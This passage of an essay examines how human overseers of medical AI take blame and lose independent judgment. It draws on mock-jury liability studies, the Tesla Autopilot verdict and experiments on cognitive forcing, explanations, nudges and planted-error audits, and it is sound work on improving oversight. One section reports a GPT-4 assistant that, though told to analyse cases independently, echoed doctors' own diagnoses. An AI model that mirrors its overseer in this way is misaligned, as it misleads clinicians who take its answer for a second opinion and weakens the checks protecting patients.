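A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that a human operator can similarly protect the reputations of an automated system and its makers, because the operator takes the blame when the system fails.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the command to close the valve, whether or not the valve had closed, so the operators thought it was closed. People were quick to call this operator error, though the operators were relying on the panel.

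The radiologist could easily end up in the same position. Her name is on the report, and the patient has probably never heard of the companies that made the two programs. Matthias's and Elish's worries can both apply to her case. If the family and the newspapers want someone to blame when nobody deserves it, they will probably choose the person whose signature they can see.

An operator who gets the blame is a crumple zone, in Elish's sense, only if she lacked real control. A radiologist who signs 50 drafts without opening the images has the control she needs but doesn't use it. To decide whether an operator had real control, a court would have to look at the details of her work, such as what the screen showed and how much time she had.

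There is some evidence that people hold the doctor most responsible. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, quotes Johns Hopkins researchers who wrote in JAMA Health Forum that "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator" because people assume the operator controls the technology. The researchers noted that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than the AI's vendor, the health system that adopted it or the regulators.

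### What mock jurors decided

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how an AI's findings affect that blame in a study published in the journal NEJM AI in 2025. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains, more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. Each read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer, and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient's side in each group:

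| What jurors read about the AI | Brain bleed (652 people) | Cancer (682 people) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI missed it too, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every row. When the AI had caught the mistake, the share of jurors siding with the patient was higher than when there was no AI, by about 17 percentage points for the bleed and 14 for the cancer. An AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist didn't significantly help the defence, at least when jurors heard nothing about the AI's error rate.

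Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty", but some of it may be fair. A warning is a reason to look again, so a radiologist who dismisses one without looking again is more at fault than one who never received it. How much more at fault depends on how often the warnings are right. In the brain bleed case, jurors who learned that half the AI's alarms were false blamed the radiologist about as often as jurors in the group without AI. In the cancer case, the same information lowered the share who blamed the radiologist by less than six percentage points, which could be due to chance with roughly 136 people in each group.

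The 1% figure helped the radiologist too, but it isn't necessarily good evidence about the AI. If only one scan in 100 shows a bleed, a program that clears every scan will be wrong about 1% of them. A juror might reasonably conclude from a low rate that the bleed was hard to see, but would also need to know how common bleeds are and how many of them the AI catches.

Members of the same team then varied how the radiologist read the scan in *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a study of 282 people. In both of the versions compared here, the AI flagged a brain bleed, the radiologist disagreed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 74.7% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it once without the AI and again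 with it. The radiologist overruled a correct warning in both cases, so the difference came from how the radiologist read the scan. The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from reading the scan twice and how much from reading it first without the AI.

All these people judged short written cases, without lawyers, expert witnesses or jury deliberation. The radiologist was the only defendant, so they could not assign part of the fault to the hospital or the AI's maker.

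### When the hospital is on trial

In a 2026 study by Choi, Kim and colleagues, people held a hospital more responsible for an injury, and were more likely to take legal action, when AI was involved than when only a human doctor was, according to Cambridge Judge Business School. In a companion study, the researchers compared three arrangements: the AI did the main task with limited oversight from the physician, the physician reviewed the AI's output, or the physician worked the AI's input into an independent assessment. People blamed the hospital least, and were least inclined to complain, when the physician was most involved.

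That gives hospitals a reason to involve their physicians more, but also a reason to make them merely look involved, which is cheaper. The school's article suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting their AI as part of a collaborative process. A hospital could present a radiologist who signs drafts at two minutes each as part of that process, and the radiologist would then be protecting the hospital in the way Elish describes.

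### Why a doctor might defer

A radiologist who wants to avoid being sued has to consider that if she overrules the AI and it was right, a patient may be harmed and a jury will hear that she ignored a warning. If the AI was wrong, she has done her job as an overseer by overruling it, but nobody sues over a harm that didn't happen. Malpractice cases therefore leave out the disagreements in which she was right.

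Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, studied how people judge a doctor who harms a patient after receiving advice from an AI. They surveyed 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts. In the scenario, an AI recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a non-standard one for a woman with ovarian cancer, her doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed her. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

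The Americans gave an average of 5.45 when the doctor accepted a recommendation for the standard dose and 4.74 when the doctor rejected it. But a doctor who rejected that recommendation also departed from standard care, so the comparison mixes two possible faults. It is more informative to hold the treatment constant:

| Dose the patient received (American ratings) | AI had recommended it | AI had recommended the other dose |
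|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Non-standard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

When the AI's advice matched the doctor's decision, the doctor's rating was about 0.4 points higher with either dose. Among the German physicians, it made a clear difference only for the non-standard dose, and among the German public only for the standard one. The effects were modest, and every average in the study was above the midpoint of the scale. Tacconelli and colleagues tested a single scenario and collected the answers in 2023 and 2024. But the American results repeat those of an earlier US experiment, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), so the pattern does not rest on one sample.

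The pressure may grow as AI tools become routine. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare* discusses the argument that once AI is part of the standard of care, doctors could be liable for ignoring it. Bettelheim reports that Bernstein worries doctors will practise "defensive medicine", ordering extra scans and examinations to protect themselves.

Deferring to the AI can also harm patients directly. In the brain bleed scenario, the patient received t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but is dangerous for someone who is bleeding. If the AI had raised a false alarm and the radiologist had accepted it, a patient with a clot might not have received the drug. The mock-jury studies didn't include that case, so they can't show whether jurors would have forgiven her for deferring.

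### A driver, a carmaker and a jury

In one American case, a jury divided the blame between a human overseer and a manufacturer. Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) describes a crash in Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019, when George McGee's Model S went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

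McGee admitted that he was wrong to let his phone distract him, and he settled separately with Angulo and the Benavides family. Tesla went to trial, and in August 2025 the jury in Benavides v. Tesla found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), Tesla has to pay more than $42 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

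Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which lists the appeal as pending, filed a brief supporting Tesla in July. It objects that the verdict would require carmakers to add features that aren't standard in the industry.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) points out that the jury found the driver, McGee, primarily responsible, and argues that punishing Tesla therefore has no legal basis. This doesn't follow from the division of responsibility for the crash alone, because punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla itself behaved. The more important dispute is whether Tesla did anything reprehensible, which the foundation denies. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that even the name "Autopilot" showed a willingness to mislead. If the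 name did lead drivers to trust the car too much, Tesla helped to cause the inattention for which the jury mostly blamed McGee. Tesla says its technology had nothing to do with the crash.

Elish's theory only partly fits this case. The nearest human took two-thirds of the fault, but he didn't shield the manufacturer, which now faces a bill of over $240 million. A jury that could divide the fault for a missed tumour might likewise hold the radiologist partly responsible for signing too quickly, the hospital for giving her two minutes, and the assistant's maker for hiding part of the image.

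### Moving the liability

In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, called for federal and state laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Bettelheim reports that it also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The American Medical Association's reasoning predates this proposal. In an interview some years ago, the association's president argued that liability belongs with those best placed to reduce the harm, who are likely to be the developer or the institution that buys the product, and often not the clinician. That argument is persuasive for the cropped tumour, because the radiologist can't see the fault to correct it. It is much less persuasive for a tumour in plain view, which she is better placed than anyone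 else to catch.

A broad shield would protect her in both cases, but it could leave the patient with nobody to sue. An AI that misses 1% of tumours may be as safe as anyone is entitled to expect, in which case the product isn't defective and the maker owes nothing. Compulsory insurance wouldn't help, since an insurer pays only when the company it insures is liable. A broad shield also fits awkwardly with the policies that American Medical Association delegates adopted at their annual meeting in June. According to *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, AI should be an assistive tool under physicians' oversight. A rule that has doctors oversee AI but never holds them liable is harder to defend than one that excuses them only for faults no overseer could catch.

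Shields might also make doctors less careful. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (Liu and Wu, 2026) provides some evidence on this. Ninety-six physicians each diagnosed ten written cases, saw ChatGPT's advice and could then change their answers. Those who read beforehand that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% right, almost the same as the 59.2% in the control group. Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI side got 49.6%, and their confidence was a significantly worse guide to whether they were right. Another group was reminded about responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, and got 71.7%.

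Both sides of the debate can cite these results. Full responsibility didn't make doctors more accurate, which counts against relying on the threat of blame. Sharing responsibility may have made them less accurate, though the ten-point difference wasn't statistically significant. Each group had only 24 physicians, and none of them risked a real lawsuit, so the experiment is a better guide to how to word on-screen reminders than to what a liability law would do.

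Manufacturers also want protection from liability. Electrek reports on a Florida bill that would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and allowed punitive damages against them only in narrow circumstances. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can file it again. If legislators protected both the manufacturers and the people who oversee their products, they would write into law the responsibility gap that philosophers have been debating.

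A narrower liability shield would protect a radiologist only if she had checked the AI's work, for example by recording her own reading before she saw the AI's and giving a reason if she overruled it. Mock jurors already treat such a radiologist more leniently, and the rule would reward her for checking the AI instead of for agreeing with it. But reading every scan twice takes time, and the hospital sets her workload. It also chooses the programs and can measure how often they fail, so it is a better candidate than the radiologist to pay for the errors that remain when she has checked properly.

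## What keeps an assisted overseer's judgment independent?

A radiologist who records her own reading before she sees the AI's is using what psychologists call cognitive forcing, a family of techniques that make people think about a case before they can rely on a machine. This may give her a better defence in court without making her a better overseer. The reason to expect better oversight is that the AI's answer could influence what she notices if she saw it first.

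### Judging before the AI does

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this with 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with an AI's help. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but had scripted it to be right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the next ten and none of the last ten. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before they heard each recording. The others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own.

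As the AI's accuracy fell, the physicians' accuracy fell too, from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging before seeing the AI's answer didn't help. In the last block, physicians who judged first got 52% right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65%.

The accuracy of the physicians' first verdicts, given before they saw the AI's answer, didn't fall significantly in any block, even the last, where the researchers had also paired each heart sound with a picture of a different one. The physicians could still hear what was wrong with a heart, but they often gave up a correct verdict after seeing the AI's answer. From the second block on, their verdicts with the AI were less accurate than their unaided first verdicts.

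Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the physicians doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. The physicians' confidence in their first verdicts had dropped by the third block, but their trust in the AI didn't clearly drop until the fourth. Six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% reported it when asked directly about changes.

Baum and Laux's test for complementary judgment would miss this, because these physicians had reached an independent judgment before they abandoned it.

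The trial covered one narrow skill in a laboratory, and the AI failed more abruptly than most real systems would. With 24 people in each group, the 12.5-point gap in the last block could be due to chance, so the trial is better evidence that judging first didn't help than that it did harm. Earlier experiments were more encouraging. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviews 35 studies. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, 199 people chose substitutes for ingredients, and cognitive forcing reduced their reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. In another, by Agudo and colleagues, people assessing a defendant's guilt were more likely to agree with a wrong AI if they saw its answer before forming their own view.

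Perhaps people stick to a first verdict only when they feel qualified to give it. The physicians in the heart-sound trial rated their own skill at listening to hearts at 3 out of 5 on average, and they believed the AI was nearly always right. A radiologist reading a chest X-ray might keep her first verdict more often, but that would need testing.

Even if she doesn't, her first verdicts could be useful to the hospital. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a doctor's first verdicts are 75% accurate and her errors are unrelated to the AI's. She would disagree with the AI on 30% of recordings if it were 90% accurate, and on 75% if it were always wrong. Software could count those disagreements and raise an alarm when they increased, even if she changed her verdict every time and never noticed a problem.

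### When the AI copies the doctor

Everett, Bunning and colleagues had seventy US doctors work through written cases with a customised version of the chatbot GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Some saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. Others wrote their answers first and then pasted them into the chatbot with the case. The chatbot was also supposed to compare the two analyses and point out where they disagreed.

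Doctors scored 85% overall when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, which was not a significant difference. Doctors without the AI scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9% higher.

This seems to favour showing doctors the AI's answer first, but the AI alone scored close to 90% and the researchers didn't plant wrong advice, so doctors who followed the AI would usually have been right. The best order for ordinary accuracy could still be the worst for catching the AI's mistakes. Romeo and Conti describe a study by Cabitza and colleagues in which radiologists and cardiologists who saw the AI's answer first made more accurate diagnoses, but wrong advice also influenced them more.

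More surprisingly, the chatbot's answers overlapped more with the doctor's when it had seen them, even though it had been instructed to analyse each case independently first. Everett and colleagues found that, after seeing the doctor's answers, its list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48% of cases. Lists it produced without seeing those answers included all three in only 3%. For recommended next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

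The researchers made this comparison after noticing the pattern in the transcripts, and it covered 58 sessions on just two patients' cases. Still, the difference in diagnoses is large. If a radiologist types "I don't see a fracture, do you?", the assistant may repeat her own opinion, and she may mistake it for a second opinion.

The hospital could prevent this by having the assistant record its answer before it receives hers. Neither would then influence the other's first answer, and the software could show her both. The trial suggests that instructing the chatbot to ignore her answer isn't enough. Even with separate answers, she would have to decide what to do when they differ, which is where the physicians in the heart-sound trial went wrong.

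### Explanations

An explanation is supposed to help with that decision by giving the overseer something to check. If the assistant says a rib is broken and marks the break, the radiologist can look there and check for herself.

The evidence on explanations is mostly disappointing. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often make users more accepting of a system without improving their decisions, and can increase misplaced trust. In a study of 92 radiologists reading mammograms, coloured maps showing which regions led to the AI's answer improved accuracy only when the answer was right. When the answer was wrong, the maps tended to encourage radiologists to diagnose disease that wasn't there. Among 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants, the simplest explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong, but complicated ones took effort to process.

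By contrast, Vasconcelos and colleagues had 731 people solve mazes with an AI's help and found that explanations can reduce over-reliance under certain conditions. They argue that people weigh the effort of using an explanation against its benefit, so an explanation is most useful when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow. This may explain why some of the results differ. With the rib marked, the radiologist knows where to look and can see if the assistant is wrong, but a note that the assistant is "87% confident" gives her nothing to compare with the image.

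Explanations are also better suited to catching false alarms than omissions. They usually account for what an AI reported, so a nodule it missed comes with no explanation. In one set of experiments in the review, people found it harder to notice an AI's missed targets than its false alarms. To catch omissions in a draft report, a radiologist needs a reason to search the parts of the image that the explanation doesn't mention.

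Romeo and Conti didn't pool the results into a single estimate, and they excluded conference papers, where much of the research on how people use computers is published. The studies they reviewed go up only to April 2025. Newer systems may give better explanations, but a more fluent explanation of a wrong answer could also be more convincing.

### Nudges

A nudge changes how a choice is presented without removing any options. For an overseer, it might be a warning, a short delay or a well-timed reminder.

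In a study also included in the review, Kupfer and colleagues asked 93 people to select job candidates with an AI dashboard. People who learned that the AI could make mistakes checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and those who checked more thoroughly tended to make better decisions. Emphasising their responsibility didn't significantly affect how much they checked. Showing one overall score for each candidate, instead of separate scores for education, skills and personality, led people to check less, though it didn't make their decisions measurably worse.

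The timing of a nudge may matter more than its wording. In Skitka's flight simulator, a "Verify" label next to every instruction made no difference. In Liu and Wu's experiment, physicians did better when a reminder about responsibility appeared as they disagreed with ChatGPT. People may stop noticing a label that is always there, while a reminder that appears only during a disagreement marks the case as unusual. Liu and Wu's experiment included so few physicians, though, that the comparison is at most suggestive.

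This kind of reminder depends on the physician having an opinion that can differ from the AI's. A radiologist who reads the AI's draft first, then sees in the image what the draft describes, will rarely trigger one. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's might therefore work better with a well-timed reminder than it did alone in the heart-sound trial, but these experiments didn't test the combination on a failing AI.

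People may also resist the nudges that work. Buçinca's participants found cognitive forcing more demanding than simple explanations and liked it less, even though it protected them better against wrong advice. A hospital that chose its software based on radiologists' preferences could end up with the less safe version.

### A job worth doing carefully

An overseer who finds the work pointless is unlikely to stay careful for long, even with good reminders. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. The course had an AI learning assistant that 159 students could use. The tutors reviewed records of students' conversations with it and wrote feedback on how it should have behaved.

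By the first workshop, halfway through the study, the tutors were calling the work boring and tedious, and they didn't know whether their feedback changed anything. In week nine, the researchers gave them a new interface that added, among other things, a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing interesting ones with other tutors. The researchers also rewrote the AI's instructions once to reflect the tutors' feedback.

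The tutors liked the filter, and sharing conversations gave them a sense of community. They still doubted that their feedback mattered, because the AI didn't keep changing in response to it. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better screen can't fix this. If a radiologist reports the same error every week and the drafting system never improves, she needs the maker to act on her reports.

The tutors' feedback was also inconsistent. One tutor noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one conversation and its opposite as a problem in another. The tutors asked for a common standard. An interface can display one, but someone has to decide what the AI ought to do, just as a hospital has to decide which nodules a report must mention before it can say that a radiologist missed one.

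The study measured how the work felt, not how many errors the tutors caught, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. Some ways of making the work more pleasant could make the oversight worse. A filter lets tutors pick the most interesting conversations, but the dull ones may contain just as many errors. Several tutors also valued learning from the AI's answers. Faas and colleagues warn that this could make the tutors' judgment depend on the system they are supposed to assess.

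### Checks that don't depend on her resisting

Most of the remedies so far are meant to help the radiologist resist advice that is already on her screen, but a hospital can also change the conditions she works in.

Evidence that doesn't pass through the assistant can help an overseer judge independently. A BCI user's stop command should bypass the decoder it has to stop, and for the same reason a radiologist should get the full image and the patient's notes directly. Romeo and Conti describe a small test of a related idea, in which 40 students evaluated loan applications with an AI. Those who also received background knowledge about lending relied less on its wrong predictions. But people don't always use the evidence they have. Skitka's students had accurate gauges in front of them, and the physicians in the heart-sound trial could replay each recording as often as they wanted.

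A second reviewer could work outside the pair of overseer and assistant. Gaube and colleagues recommend several layers of oversight: one person corrects individual outputs as they appear, another looks for patterns across many cases and has the system redesigned or retrained, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. In their radiology example, a senior radiologist audits the decisions of those who work with the AI. They haven't tested this proposal. Skitka's group found that a second crew member didn't reduce errors, but a crewmate who works with the same aid isn't outside the pair. The senior radiologist should read the image before seeing the draft, the assistant's advice or the signed report. Any assistant she uses should make different mistakes from the first one.

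An overseer can't reread everything, so she would probably check a sample. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the legal scholar Nicholson Price's proposal that experts audit random samples of a medical AI's work. The proposal is meant partly for systems that run with little involvement from clinicians. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price also argues for monitoring how well the human and the AI perform together over time.

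Random audits are better at measuring errors than at stopping them. Suppose ten in every 1,000 signed reports contain a serious error, and the senior radiologist rereads 50 of each 1,000 at random. Each sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of the ten. Over a year or two, though, the samples would show whether the error rate was rising.

Limits set in advance don't depend on anyone's attention in the moment. The hospital could bar the drafting system from reporting on children's X-rays, or suspend it whenever radiologists' first verdicts disagree with it unusually often. The researchers who treated depression with a brain stimulator similarly capped its daily bursts. But somebody has to foresee the problem and choose the right threshold. Faas and colleagues report that nobody has yet studied this method of oversight empirically, so the case for it rests on argument.

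The same is true of approving plans instead of single steps. Claude Code's users reject far more plans than individual actions, which suggests that they read the plans but doesn't show that they would catch more planted errors. In radiology, the overseer might approve a rule for how the assistant crops chest X-rays instead of judging each crop. She would have more time to think about the rule, but a mistake in it would affect every patient.

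Regular unaided practice has some indirect support. In a study of 210 nurses and physicians assessing wounds, those who diagnosed better on their own, or had specific training in wound care, were less likely to agree with false AI advice. This suggests that skill protects people from bad advice, so practice that maintains it should help, but it doesn't show that a day a week without the assistant would be enough. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging each case before seeing the AI's advice could also preserve skill, though each case would take longer. Practice alone wouldn't restore an overseer's standard that had already shifted.

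### Planting errors

A hospital that adopts any of these remedies still has to test whether it works there. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, a commentary on the heart-sound trial, Neely (2026) argues that a review step nobody has tested shows only that someone signed off. Neely proposes measuring how often reviewers catch deliberately planted errors and setting thresholds at which a person must decide instead of the machine.

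For example, the radiologist's hospital might slip 50 drafts with known errors into her usual work over several months, using old X-rays from patients whose later diagnoses are known. All the numbers in this example are invented. The software intercepts these reports after she has dealt with them, so none can reach a patient's record. She knows that the hospital plants errors, but not when.

She catches 40 of the 50 planted errors, or 80%. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 67% to 89%. The hospital can be fairly confident that she catches more than half of errors like these, but not that she catches three-quarters. It would need roughly 250 planted errors to narrow the interval to about five points either side.

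The total can also hide the most important result. Suppose the assistant recommended rejecting 35 of the wrong drafts and approving the other 15:

| Assistant's advice on the wrong draft | Planted errors | Errors she caught |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 35 | 34 (97%) |
| Approve | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| Total | 50 | 40 (80%) |

She caught only six of the 15 errors that the assistant missed. The interval around that rate is wide, from about 20% to 64%, so the hospital can't yet judge how well she does in the cases where it most needs her. It should plant more errors that the assistant misses.

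The 80% figure also covers only the planted errors. If the hospital plants missed fractures, it doesn't learn whether she would catch a summary that leaves out an old operation, and nobody can plant a kind of error they haven't thought of. The hospital should also keep planted errors rare, because if one draft in five is wrong, she will soon expect mistakes and look harder than she normally would. And it has to count the good drafts she makes worse.

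### Reversing the advice

The planted errors show only how often she is right. To find out how far her verdict depends on the assistant, the hospital can change the assistant's advice and see whether her verdict changes with it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a published study in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Among the least experienced radiologists, accuracy was 79.7% when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

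Each radiologist saw the right and the wrong suggestions on different mammograms, so part of the fall could be because the images with wrong suggestions were harder. To address this, suppose the hospital prepares 60 matched pairs of old X-rays with draft reports (the numbers are again invented). The two cases in a pair are about equally difficult and have the same correct verdict, which is "approve" for half the pairs and "reject" for the rest. The assistant gives the right advice on one randomly chosen case in each pair and the wrong advice on the other. The radiologist sees the two cases weeks apart.

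| Her verdicts on the two cases | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Right both times | 33 |
| Right with right advice, wrong with wrong advice | 21 |
| Wrong with right advice, right with wrong advice | 2 |
| Wrong both times | 4 |

Her verdict followed the advice in 21 of the 60 pairs, or 35%, with an interval from about 24% to 48%. Some of these may be coincidences, because no two X-rays are exactly alike and people aren't perfectly consistent. In two pairs she went against the advice both times, which gives a rough idea of how often such coincidences happen. Subtracting those two leaves 19 pairs, or about 32%, which equals the difference between her accuracy with right advice (90%) and with wrong advice (58%).

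If the assistant is usually right, she will make fewer mistakes by giving its advice some weight, so following it isn't a fault in itself. But the hospital can't describe her as an independent check if the advice determines about a third of her verdicts. The share could be higher on cases harder than those in the test.

A low figure doesn't always show independent judgment. A radiologist who approved every draft without reading it would give the same verdicts whatever the assistant recommended, so on this test alone she would look perfectly independent. Her failure to catch any of the planted errors would reveal that she wasn't reviewing the drafts.

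In both tests, the hospital should take the right answers from patients' later histories, not from colleagues who may share the assistant's standard. If the assistant selects what she sees, the tests won't detect the effect of that selection unless the hospital varies it too. The hospital could show her a cropped image in one case of a pair and the full image in the other. If she finds the tumours on the full images but misses them on the cropped ones, the hospital needs to change the cropping, because telling her to be more careful won't help.
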